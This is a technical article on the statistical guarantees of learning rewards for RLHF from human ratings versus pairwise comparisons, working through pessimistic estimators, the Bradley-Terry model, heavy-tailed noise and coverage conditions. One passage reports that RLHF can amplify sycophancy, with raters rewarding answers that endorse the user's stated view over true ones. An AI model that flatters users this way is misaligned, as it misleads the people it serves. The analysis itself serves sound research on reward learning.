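# How systematic human bias changes the guarantees of learning rewards from ratings and from comparisons

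## Ratings, comparisons and what an error bound says

In reward learning, a system learns from human judgements how good its possible outputs are. Chatbot developers rely on it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, an algorithm fits a numerical score (the reward) to those judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high scores.

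People judge answers mainly by rating them or comparing them. To give a rating, a person assigns one answer a number on an absolute scale, and to make a comparison, they choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A collection of comparisons is also called preference data. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), reward models in standard RLHF pipelines typically learn from comparisons, though they can also learn from ratings and written critiques.

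Researchers have long disagreed about whether to collect ratings or comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report that most published findings favour comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues the opposite. Ratings are quick to give and much more abundant, but the best items can cluster at the top of the scale, where their scores no longer distinguish them. Comparisons take more effort because a person has to keep two texts in mind. Fageot and colleagues also list comparisons as less prone to biases such as rating inflation, though they are summarising a common view and did not measure this themselves. This claim matters because the provable limits on how badly a learned system will do change when people err consistently in one direction.

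### One prompt, two answers

Most of the proofs concern the contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which the system sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. For a chatbot, the context is the prompt and the action is the answer. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from this setting because the people who trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, ranked answers based on the current prompt alone. The bandit is "offline" when the learner has a fixed dataset of past judgements and cannot collect more.

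Every answer a to a prompt s has a true reward r(s, a), the value that the answer really has, which the learner never observes. A policy π is a rule that picks an answer for each prompt. Its suboptimality is the average true reward lost by using it instead of the best policy, π*:

SubOpt(π) = average over prompts s of [ r(s, π*(s)) − r(s, π(s)) ]

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, with true rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that picks A has a suboptimality of zero, and one that picks B has a suboptimality of 0.3. If this prompt makes up a quarter of all traffic and the policy gets every other prompt right, picking B gives an overall suboptimality of 0.075. Errors in the estimated rewards don't increase suboptimality as long as the best answer still has the highest estimate. For example, a learner that estimates 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B is far off on both but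 still picks A.

### How a learner uses ratings

The obvious method is to pick the answer with the highest average rating. It goes wrong when some answers have very few ratings. Suppose raters can only give a thumbs up (1) or a thumbs down (0), and A gets a thumbs up 80% of the time and B 50%. The dataset has 100 ratings of A and one of B. In half of such datasets, B's only rating is a thumbs up, which gives B a perfect average that A will almost never match, so the learner picks B. That choice loses 0.3 in true average rating, so the expected loss is 0.15.

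Having more answers to choose from makes matters worse. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the best answer always earns 1/2 and each rival earns 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. With ten rivals, each rated once, the chance that at least one is rated above the best answer is 94%. The paper also proves that for any dataset of 500 or more ratings, there is some problem on which the highest-average rule loses almost 0.3 in expectation, even though over 90% of the ratings are of the best answer.

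Their remedy is pessimism: lower the estimated reward of answers with little data, so that the learner does not choose lucky estimates. The learner that does this is known as LCB, for lower confidence bound. For a single prompt it scores each answer as

average rating − √( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) )

where K is the number of answers, m is the number of ratings that this answer has, and δ is a small probability of failure that the designer accepts. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far the average of m ratings between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. With two answers and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 for an answer with a hundred ratings and 1.48 for an answer with one. An average of 0.8 for A becomes a score of 0.65, B's perfect 1 becomes −0.48, and the learner picks A.

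### How a learner uses comparisons

A comparison contains no number to average, so the learner needs an assumption that links choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)) )

The two answers above differ in reward by 0.3, so raters would pick the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or 57.4%, and the worse one about 43% of the time. Only the difference in reward enters the formula, and larger differences make the choices more reliable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The unit of reward is therefore part of the assumption. On a ten-point scale the same two answers would score 8 and 5, and under the same formula raters would pick A 95% of the time. Zhu and colleagues note that dividing all rewards by a "temperature" can adjust for this; they set it to 1.

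The learner then fits rewards by maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. If A wins 57 comparisons out of 100, the task is to find the gap g that maximises

57 ln p(g) + 43 ln(1 − p(g)), where p(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

The maximum lies where p(g) = 0.57, so the fitted gap is ln(57/43), or 0.28, close to the true 0.3. But its standard error is about 0.2, so even a hundred comparisons are not enough to be sure which of the two answers ranks higher.

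The fit does not determine the overall level of the rewards. Rewards of 0.80 and 0.52 explain the choices as well as 0.14 and −0.14 do. The modeller has to set the level by convention, and both Zhu and colleagues and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) make the fitted parameters sum to zero. Learning from comparisons also requires pessimism. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 however large the dataset grows, while a pessimistic version of the same fit (pessimistic MLE) converges to the best answer.

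### Upper bounds, lower bounds and rates

An upper bound is a ceiling on the suboptimality, valid for every problem that meets the stated assumptions. For LCB with a single prompt, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that once the dataset passes a modest minimum size, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

SubOpt ≤ 2 √( C* ln(2K/δ) / N )

Here N is the total number of ratings and C* measures coverage, meaning how well the dataset includes the answers that the best policy would give. With one prompt, C* is 1 divided by the best answer's share of the data. (With several prompts it is the worst ratio, over all prompts, between how often the prompt comes up in use and how often the data pair it with its best answer.)

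Suppose half of the ratings concern A, so C* = 2, and keep δ = 0.05. The ceiling on the loss is 0.19 with a thousand ratings and 0.06 with ten thousand. In the two-answer example the only possible losses are 0 and 0.3, so any ceiling below 0.3 means that the learner has picked A, and 390 ratings are enough for that. If only one rating in a hundred concerns A, it takes about 19,500 ratings. If A never appears in the data, no number of ratings is enough. Poor coverage of bad answers is much less of a problem, because the penalty lowers their estimated rewards.

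The rate of an error bound is the power of n, the number of judgements, at which the bound shrinks. Halving the bound takes four times as many judgements at a rate of n^(−1/2) and sixteen times as many at n^(−1/4). Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many at the first rate and ten thousand times as many at the second.

Rates describe how bounds shrink as datasets get large, but constants can matter more in small datasets. A bound of 20n^(−1/2) stays above a bound of n^(−1/4) until n reaches 160,000. The constants in published theorems tend to be larger than necessary. When Rashidinejad and colleagues move from one prompt to many, the factor under the root in their penalty rises from 1/2 to 2,000. This makes the penalty about 63 times as large, not counting any change in the logarithm. The increase presumably makes the proof easier, and is not an estimate of how much data a developer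 needs.

Some lower bounds apply to every algorithm. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when C* is at least 2, no method can guarantee a loss of smaller order than √(C*/N) on all problems with one prompt, so LCB is optimal in that setting up to a logarithmic factor. Other lower bounds apply to a single algorithm, such as the one showing that the highest-average rule fails. That failure doesn't mean the ratings are inadequate, because LCB succeeds with the same ratings. Both kinds of bound concern worst cases, which may be problems constructed for the proof.

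### Noise and bias

All these bounds assume that the learner's estimates settle on the true rewards as data accumulate. Whether they do depends on the kind of error people make. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) models each rating of video quality as the true quality plus the rater's bias plus random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, averaging m independent ratings shrinks it to σ/√m, so noise of 0.2 in one rating becomes 0.02 in the average of a hundred. Averaging does not shrink bias in this way, and a bias of 0.1 is still 0.1 after a million ratings. With systematic bias, the averages settle on h(r), the average rating people give to an answer whose true reward is r.

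Whether a rater's bias can be treated as noise depends partly on who the raters are. In *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026), the biases of individual raters only add variance, and enough independent votes recover the true quality if lenient and harsh raters balance out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters who share an error because they work under the same distressing conditions, and argues that this error can survive aggregation and enter the learned reward. The argument is analytical, and its illustrative numbers still need testing.

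Biases fall into four kinds, with very different effects on answers A and B. In the last column of the table, raters choose by applying the BTL formula to their biased impression of each answer.

| Kind of bias | Example | Average rating of A (true 0.8) | Average rating of B (true 0.5) | Chance that A wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | One rater adds 0.1 to everything | 0.90 | 0.60 | 57.4% |
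| Difference between raters | A harsh rater (−0.2) rates A, a lenient one (+0.2) rates B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 57.4% |
| Order-reversing | Raters add 0.4 to answers that flatter the user, as B does | 0.80 | 0.90 | 47.5% |
| Order-preserving distortion | The average rating is the square of the true reward | 0.64 | 0.25 | 59.6% |

A constant shift by a single rater is harmless under both kinds of feedback. If the rater adds c to every rating, each average rises by c, the LCB penalties stay put because they depend only on counts, and the gap between A and B does not move. In a comparison, the shift multiplies every term of the BTL formula by e^c, which cancels:

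e^(r(A)+c) / ( e^(r(A)+c) + e^(r(B)+c) ) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

Relatedly, Li and colleagues observe that bias is relative. Adding a constant to every true quality and subtracting it from every rater's bias does not change their model's fit, so ratings alone cannot reveal a shift that all raters share.

The shift no longer cancels when a rater reaches the top of the scale, because the rater can't go any higher and good answers get squeezed together. It also cancels only among answers to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged. But when they kept the best-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts, as a developer might when filtering training data, the average helpfulness of the selected answers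 fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This problem doesn't affect a bandit policy's suboptimality, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

The shift returns in another form when raters have different biases. In the table, the harsh rater and the lenient rater each have a constant bias, but the order of the averages still flips because each of them rated a different answer. If both had rated both answers, the order would have been right. A comparison avoids this problem as long as one person judges the pair. This assumes that each rater's bias is a single number, as in the earlier models of video raters that *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) collects, so the bias cannot make the same person favour one answer over another.

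An order-reversing bias makes some worse answer look better on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an example in which raters reward answers for endorsing the view the user has signalled, at the expense of true answers. More data then increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer, whether it learns from ratings or comparisons.

An order-preserving bias distorts the size of rewards but never makes a worse answer look better on average, so a learner with unlimited data would still choose correctly. With limited data, the bias does harm by shrinking some of the gaps between rewards. Squaring widens the gap between A and B from 0.30 to 0.39, but it shrinks the gap between two poor answers worth 0.2 and 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.03, which the same amount of noise hides far more easily. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*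 (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) passes the true reward through an order-preserving distortion and derives the effect on the suboptimality of policies learned from ratings and from comparisons. Its conclusion about the two kinds of feedback depends on whether comparisons suffer the same distortion as ratings.

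## Rare extreme ratings when data are thin

LCB penalises answers with few ratings so that one lucky rating can't decide which answer the learner picks. Ji and colleagues prove that this protection can fail. In their Theorem 1, LCB loses a constant amount of reward however large the dataset is, even though half of the ratings are of the best answer and people's average ratings put the answers in the right order.

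The failure occurs only with heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme values far more often than normal (bell-curve) noise with the same variance. In Ji and colleagues' model, a rating is h(r) plus noise. In their running example, the noise is the square of a normal error, with the error's original sign kept. About one such rating in 600 is at least five standard deviations too high, compared with one in 3.5 million under normal noise.

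Their version of LCB also uses a different penalty from the one based on Hoeffding's inequality. For an answer with m ratings it is

c V √( ln(K/δ) / m )

where V is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the noise, c is a constant, and K and δ are as before. The learner therefore knows how much ratings vary, but not how often they are extreme.

### A problem that grows with the dataset

The construction adapts one that Rashidinejad and colleagues used to show that the highest-average rule can fail. Their problem has N³ answers for a dataset of N ratings, so almost no rival gets more than one rating. Each rival's reward is either zero or slightly more than the best answer's, with equal probability. LCB performs well on this problem because the Hoeffding penalty on a single rating is larger than any possible reward.

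Ji and colleagues use n² answers for n ratings and replace the two-valued rewards with heavy-tailed noise. Half of the ratings go to the best answer and the rest are spread evenly over its rivals. They show that, with probability at least 1/e (about 37%), no rival has more than one rating. The true figure is closer to 88%, because only about n/2 ratings go to rivals. At least a tenth of the dataset then consists of single ratings of worse answers, and LCB fails if even one of these ratings is high enough to overcome the penalty.

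With c = √2, the standard choice for normal noise, the penalty on a lone rating is V√(2 ln(K/δ)). Normal noise exceeds this penalty with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that it does so for any of K answers is at most δ. For signed-square noise, the probability for each lone rating is roughly e^(−1.2√ln(K/δ)), up to a slowly varying factor. When K = n², this probability shrinks more slowly than 1/n, while the number of lone ratings grows in proportion to n. The expected number of lone ratings whose noise exceeds the penalty therefore goes to infinity.

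The table shows this calculation for a best answer worth 0.8 and other answers worth 0.5, with no bias, noise of standard deviation 0.2, and δ = 0.05.

| Ratings | Answers | Lone ratings of rivals | Penalty on a lone rating | Chance that a given lone rating wins | Chance that LCB picks a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.99 | 1 in 1,240 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 500 | 1.16 | 1 in 4,200 | 11% |
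| 10,000 | 100 million | 5,000 | 1.31 | 1 in 9,700 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 50,000 | 1.44 | 1 in 19,000 | 93% |

With normal noise of the same size, the chance in the last column is below one in a million in every row.

The published proof is looser than this. It gives a failure probability of about 0.2, and it replaces the slowly shrinking chance with a power of n, so it works only if that power is small enough. Without that replacement, the conclusion still holds for any constant c, and the failure probability approaches 1.

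### What the theorem establishes

The proof of Theorem 1 shows that for each n there is a problem, with n² answers, on which LCB fails with n ratings. This is weaker than the theorem's wording, which seems to imply that a single problem makes LCB fail at every large sample size. If the problem stays fixed while the data grow, LCB learns it. With a million answers, for example, each rival has about a hundred ratings by the time the dataset reaches 200 million. The averages are then close to their expected values, the penalties are small, and LCB picks the best answer.

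The result is still relevant to chatbots, because a prompt has practically endless possible answers and raters rarely see the same one twice. But LCB keeps a separate average for each answer here, whereas a chatbot developer would use a reward model, which shares information between similar answers. The theorem doesn't cover that case.

LCB may also start to fail only when the dataset is very large. Corollary 1 of the same paper gives an example in which the best answer has a reward of 0.75 and its rivals have a reward of 0.5. Ratings of an answer with reward r average r², with noise proportional to r². LCB's penalty has to allow for the noisiest possible answer, which has a reward of 1 and four times as much noise as the rivals. If c = √2, δ = 0.05 and the underlying normal error has standard deviation 1, LCB's chance of picking a rival reaches 50% only at around 10^25 ratings. A smaller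 c would lower this number, and the paper doesn't specify c. The failure rates in the table become high with far fewer ratings because they are based on equal noise for every answer.

Ji and colleagues present the theorem as part of the case against ratings, but human bias plays no role in the failure. LCB fails even in the table's example, where h(r) = r. In Corollary 1 the bias even helps slightly, because squaring widens the gap between 0.75 and 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.31.

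The theorem also requires that ratings have no maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty on a lone rating eventually exceeds the highest possible rating, and an answer with only one rating can no longer win. A milder version of the problem can still arise in small datasets. Suppose the best answer averages 0.4 over 500 ratings, and 500 rivals have one rating each. Raters normally give a rival 0.1, but one time in a hundred they misclick and give it 1. The standard deviation is below 0.1, so the learner sets V = 0.1. With a million possible answers, the penalty on a lone rating is 0.58, so a rival with a misclicked rating scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, while the best answer scores 0.37. There is a 99% chance of at least one misclick, so LCB almost always picks a bad answer. If the number of answers grows as n², the penalty becomes large enough to prevent this at about 3,000 ratings. The Hoeffding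 penalty avoids the problem from the start because it uses the length of the scale, and it takes almost 3 points off a lone rating.

The theorem doesn't show that comparisons would do better on the same problem either, because Ji and colleagues' error bound for comparisons grows with the number of answers and gives no guarantee when there are n² of them.

### Does the learner need to know the shape of the noise?

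Ji and colleagues conclude that the learner needs to know the shape of the noise distribution, not just its variance. They consider this unrealistic for human raters, but their own fix depends on it. They raise the logarithm in the penalty to a power q, where q describes how heavy the tails are (1 for normal noise, 2 for the signed square), and prove that LCB then converges.

The paper gives an explicit penalty for the signed-square noise. In the table's example with 1,000 ratings, the penalty takes about 19 points off an answer with a single rating and only 0.2 off the best answer, so LCB now picks the best answer. However, the theorem behind this repair doesn't apply to the problem it is supposed to fix, because it requires enough data on every answer that could appear in the dataset, and with n² answers that condition never holds. The condition looks stronger than necessary, since the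 argument only needs plenty of ratings for the best answer.

The claim that the learner must know the shape is too strong. Theorem 1 shows that one particular penalty fails when the learner knows only the variance, and a different penalty succeeds with the same knowledge. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of m ratings misses its expected value by b or more with probability at most V²/(mb²), whatever the shape of the noise. Let the penalty for an answer with m of the n ratings be

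V √(n/δ) / m

The chance that this answer's average is off by more than its penalty is then at most δm/n. These bounds sum to exactly δ over all rated answers, no matter how many answers exist. If the learner ignores unrated answers and there is no bias, its loss is at most twice the penalty on the best answer. When half of the ratings concern that answer, the bound on the loss is 4V/√(δn), which shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

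With 1,000 ratings, V = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 28 points from an answer with a single rating and 0.06 from the best answer. The learner picks the best answer with probability at least 95%, even if there are a billion answers. The weakness of this penalty is that it becomes ten times as large when δ, the permitted risk of failure, falls to a hundredth of its value.

Statisticians have better estimators for that purpose. The best known is the median of means, which splits the ratings of an answer into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. One absurd rating can spoil only its own block, and the estimate goes badly wrong only if about half of the blocks do. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to learning from fixed datasets. If the variance is finite, then with m ratings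 and an allowed failure probability of δ, the error of the median of means is at most a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/m), compared with 1/√(δm) for the ordinary average. Splitting a 5% risk equally over a million answers makes δ equal to 5 in 100 million, so √(1/δ) is about 4,500 and √ln(1/δ) is about 4.

The guarantee requires 8 ln(2/δ) blocks, rounded up, with at least two ratings in each. At a 5% risk, that means 30 blocks, or 60 ratings, for one answer, and 141 blocks, or 282 ratings, for each of a million answers sharing the risk. An answer with a single rating has no median of means, so the learner has to leave it out. On the problem in Theorem 1, most of the benefit comes from excluding answers with too few ratings, because at most three answers can have 282 of the 1,000 ratings and the best answer is one of them.

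Another option is the truncated mean, which, in the form that *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) uses, counts any value beyond a threshold as zero before averaging. It suits ratings less well than the median of means does. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change which option the truncated mean selects, so relabelling a scale from 0 to 10 as −5 to 5 might produce a different policy. The median of means shifts by the same constant as the ratings.

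Both estimators also work when the variance is infinite, as long as the moment of order 1 + α is finite for some α > 0, but the error then shrinks more slowly, as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1/2, halving the error takes eight times as many ratings. If the noise is so extreme that the mean doesn't exist, neither estimator is valid, and *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) proposes averaging medians instead. Ratings on a bounded scale always have finite variance, so this last case matters little for human feedback.

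To make the learner pessimistic, Zhu, Wan and colleagues split the dataset into parts, estimate the value of each action on each part, and rank actions by a low quantile of those estimates instead of the median. The method needs no formula for the noise, but someone has to choose the quantile and the number of parts. They tested it on standard simulated control tasks after adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. Its scores were about 30% higher than the unmodified algorithm's on one dataset of expert behaviour, and about three times as high in a simulated kitchen. Averaging the estimates did worse than taking their median, so the gain did not come just from splitting the data. The experiments used no human raters and don't show how heavy the tails of real ratings are.

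## Comparisons assumed to be free of bias

Ji and colleagues also prove upper bounds on LCB's loss when ratings are biased. If the average rating is the square of the true reward, these bounds shrink only at a rate of n^(−1/4), because squaring shrinks the gaps between low rewards. They contrast these bounds with Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for comparisons, which shrinks at n^(−1/2). Zhu and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the BTL model with the true rewards. Later analyses, including *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), make the same assumption.

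### What the fit gets right

Zhu and colleagues describe each answer by d known numbers, its features, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features might be what remains after removing the network's last layer. The learner has to find the d weights. Since comparisons depend only on gaps between rewards, the natural measure of error is

E² = average over the n comparisons of (fitted gap − true gap)²

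Leaving out a small regularisation term, their Lemma 3.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) / γ

where C is an unspecified constant. The quantity γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater prefers one answer of a pair to the other. For the answers worth 0.8 and 0.5, p is 57.4% and p(1 − p) is 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25. If raters pick the better answer 99% of the time, it drops to about 0.01. Choices that nearly always go the same way look much the same whether the gap is 5 or 6, so they determine its size poorly.

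The proof bounds how far chance variation in the raters' choices can move the best fit, which is the point where the likelihood is highest. This variation changes the slope of the likelihood by an amount of order √(d/n). The likelihood's curvature is at least γ, so the best fit can move by at most roughly √(d/n) divided by γ.

### Why the best fit can still pick a bad answer

E is an average over the pairs that people compared, and it can be tiny while the estimate for one important answer is badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues' problem with four answers, on which the plain fit never becomes reliable, works this way. Two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every answer and only makes the weights sum to zero.)

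| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one misleading choice | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

Every comparison but one is between answers 1 and 2, which differ only in the feature worth 0.1. With a large dataset, the learner estimates that weight almost exactly. The remaining comparison, between answers 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the other weight. The rater prefers answer 2, the worse one, with probability 27%. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the other weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, and the learner picks answer 1 and loses 1.0. The expected loss approaches 0.27 as the dataset grows, well above the 0.1 in the theorem. Yet with 10,000 comparisons, E is only about 0.02, because only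 one of them is misleading.

Nobody in this example is biased. As in Ji and colleagues' Theorem 1, the failure depends on a problem that changes with n, because the dataset contains only one comparison of answers 2 and 3 however large it is. If such comparisons made up a fixed 1% of the data, the plain fit would get the weight right with enough data.

Pessimistic MLE starts from the same fit but keeps a confidence set of all weights that are close enough to the fit by the measure E. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the set give it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. The last column of the table shows the result for a large dataset. The learner picks answer 4, even though nobody compared it with anything, because nearly all the comparisons concern the one feature it has. With less data it may pick answer 3, for a loss of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues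 simulated the problem 100 times at each of several dataset sizes between 10 and 500. The plain fit kept leading to bad choices, while the loss of the pessimistic version shrank as the datasets grew.

The n^(−1/2) rate follows from a short argument. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its lowest average reward in the confidence set. If the set contains the true weights, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

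J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*)

The left inequality holds because Ĵ is a minimum over a set that includes the true reward, and the right one holds because the learner chose π̂ to maximize Ĵ. So the suboptimality, J(π*) − J(π̂), is at most J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), the amount by which Ĵ underestimates the best policy's value. That amount is at most twice the radius of the confidence set times a coverage number, and the radius shrinks as n^(−1/2). As with LCB, bad answers do not enter the calculation.

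Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order Λ√(d/n) across all problems whose coverage number is at most Λ. This lower bound matches the upper bound in n and d but has no factor of 1/γ, so it doesn't show that the factor is necessary.

The guarantee extends to rankings of several answers. The learner can fit each ranking as a whole or split it into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. Both methods converge, but fitting the whole ranking is more accurate in large samples.

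The guarantee is harder to extend to other reward models. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* finds that when the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the usual procedure of fitting a reward and then training on it has an extra error that more data can't remove. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear reward functions has a similar term. For neural networks, they suggest approximate forms of pessimism, such as the penalty that kept InstructGPT close to the original model during training.

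### Separate rewards for every answer

Ji and colleagues avoid the question of features by giving each of A answers to each of S prompts its own reward between 0 and R. There are then SA unknowns. Their Theorem 4 states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt ≤ c C† R (fitting error + sampling error)

fitting error = √( (SA + ln(1/δ)) / n ) / γ

sampling error = SA √( ln(n/δ) / n )

γ = 1 / ( 2 + e^(R√(SA)) + e^(−R√(SA)) )

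Here c is an unspecified constant and C† is the coverage coefficient for comparisons. The proof has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from the rewards so that they sum to zero, as the fit requires.
2. Use the pessimism argument above to reduce the loss to the error in the estimated reward of the best policy.
3. Multiply by C† to turn this into an error over pairs of answers, weighted by how often the data collection draws each pair.
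4. Apply Zhu and colleagues' lemma, which gives the fitting error. The lemma concerns the pairs that happen to be in the dataset, so the proof adds the sampling error to cover the difference between the dataset and the distribution it came from.

Zhu and colleagues measure coverage on the dataset itself, so their bound has no sampling error. The sampling and fitting errors both shrink at n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, but a small γ greatly increases the fitting error. With R = 1 and SA = 100, γ is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the fitting error about 22,000 times larger.

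### Most of that factor comes from the proof

A value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for p(1 − p) would mean that raters pick the better of two answers 99.995% of the time. That can't happen when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the largest possible gap between two rewards is then 1, and raters pick the better answer 73% of the time at that gap.

The mismatch arises because Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector. A vector of SA rewards, each between −R and R, can have length R√(SA), and Ji and colleagues use that length to calculate γ when they should use the largest possible gap between two rewards. Their learner already restricts every fitted reward to that range, so no gap can exceed 2R. Using 2R instead makes γ about 0.105 for R = 1, regardless of the number of answers.

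| Prompt-answer pairs (SA) | 1/γ in Theorem 4 | 1/γ with gaps limited to 2R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 150 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 485 million | 9.5 |

The change needs no new mathematics. Zhu and colleagues' appendix on nonlinear reward functions bounds each reward directly and uses twice that bound for the gap, and *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* also bounds rewards directly. Zhu and colleagues' main text also contains a small mistake. The lemma states γ with a gap of LB, where L bounds the length of the features and B bounds the length of the weights, but the proof uses 2LB. The mistake doesn't invalidate Theorem 4 when there are at least four prompt-answer pairs, because R√(SA) is then at least 2R.

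The size of γ also affects the algorithm, because the learner uses it to set the radius of the confidence set. If SA = 100, δ = 0.05 and all unspecified constants equal 1, then with the published γ the set contains every permitted reward function until there are about three billion comparisons. Until then, every policy has the same lowest reward, −1, so the data do not affect the choice of policy. With γ = 0.105, this stage ends after about 600 comparisons.

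With C† = 1, the published version of the whole bound falls below 0.3 at about 560 billion comparisons, and the corrected version at about three million. The sampling error accounts for most of those three million. If the learner measured coverage on the dataset, as in Zhu and colleagues' version, about 100,000 comparisons would be enough.

Some dependence on the scale remains after the correction. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the BTL formula stays the same, limiting gaps to 20 gives a 1/γ of 485 million. The factor is this large because large gaps are hard to measure. Choosing between two answers that far apart is easy, though, so the bound can be very loose for a simple decision.

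### Coverage for comparisons

For ratings, coverage depends on how often the best answer appears in the data. For comparisons it also depends on what people compare it with. Ji and colleagues define

C†² = largest value of (average error on the best answers)² / (average squared error on the gaps)

The average in the numerator weights prompts by how often they occur in use, and the average in the denominator weights pairs by how often data collection draws them. The maximum is over all reward errors that sum to zero and are not all zero.

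Suppose a single prompt has three answers, A, B and C, where A is the best and A and C are compared only indirectly, through B. If half of the comparisons are between A and B and half between B and C, C† is 1.05. If only 1% are between A and B, C† rises to 6.7, and reaching the same bound takes about 40 times as many comparisons.

The definition breaks down when there are several prompts that differ in frequency, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt makes up 75% of use and another 25%, and the learner's rewards are 1 too high for every answer to the common prompt and 1 too low for every answer to the rare one. The reward gaps within each prompt are correct, so the denominator is zero, but the average error on the best answers is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. C† is therefore infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee. If all prompts are equally frequent, such errors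 cancel.

The error in this example is harmless because it is a constant shift within a prompt. Requiring the errors to sum to zero within each prompt removes it. Under this requirement, C† is 0.5 with two answers per prompt and comparisons in the same 75:25 proportion.

A related problem arises even with one prompt, and centring the rewards does not solve it. If people compare A and B any number of times but never compare C, errors of 0.5 on A, 0.5 on B and −1 on C sum to zero and leave the gap between A and B correct, so C† is again infinite. A single bad answer that nobody compared is therefore enough to void the guarantee. Ji and colleagues describe their condition as essentially requiring coverage of the answers that the best policy gives, but the condition as written is much stronger.

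Zhu and colleagues' original theorem avoids both problems by measuring rewards relative to a reference point that the learner chooses. They recommend the most common feature vector in the data. With separate rewards, the learner could choose one reference answer per prompt. If B is the reference in the last example, only the gap between A and B matters and the coefficient is 1. A chain of comparisons must then link the best answer to the reference, but a bad answer outside the chain does no harm.

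### What the contrast with ratings rests on

Once coverage is repaired, comparisons from unbiased raters allow a rate of n^(−1/2). But LCB achieves the same rate with unbiased ratings on a bounded scale. Its bound for a single prompt also has no factor of 1/γ and grows much more slowly with the number of answers. The difference between the n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/2) rates arises only because Ji and colleagues distort the rewards behind the ratings but not those behind the comparisons.

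Even then, the better rate may matter only for very large datasets. If the bound for ratings were exactly n^(−1/4), Theorem 4's bound with SA = 100 and the other constants at 1 would drop below it only at about 2.5 × 10²¹ comparisons. With the corrected γ and no sampling error, it would do so at about 90 million. The real bounds for ratings also have constants, so these figures only indicate how much the number of comparisons needed depends on the proof.

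Ji and colleagues also infer from Theorem 1 that ratings may need better coverage than comparisons. Theorem 4 doesn't support this, since its coverage condition fails if one answer is missing from the comparisons. Comparisons do have an advantage over ratings on an unlimited scale, because a choice between two answers can't take an extreme value, but they don't have this advantage over thumbs up or down ratings.

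Ji and colleagues treat comparisons as unbiased because, in studies they cite, people choose fairly accurately among a small number of options. If those studies are right, the theorem's contrast between ratings and comparisons reflects a real difference, but the theorem assumes that difference and is not evidence for it. They acknowledge this, attributing the faster rate to the BTL model's lack of bias and mild noise, and ask whether the advantage of comparisons "mostly comes from the modeling aspect". To find out, they then give the comparisons the same bias function as the ratings.

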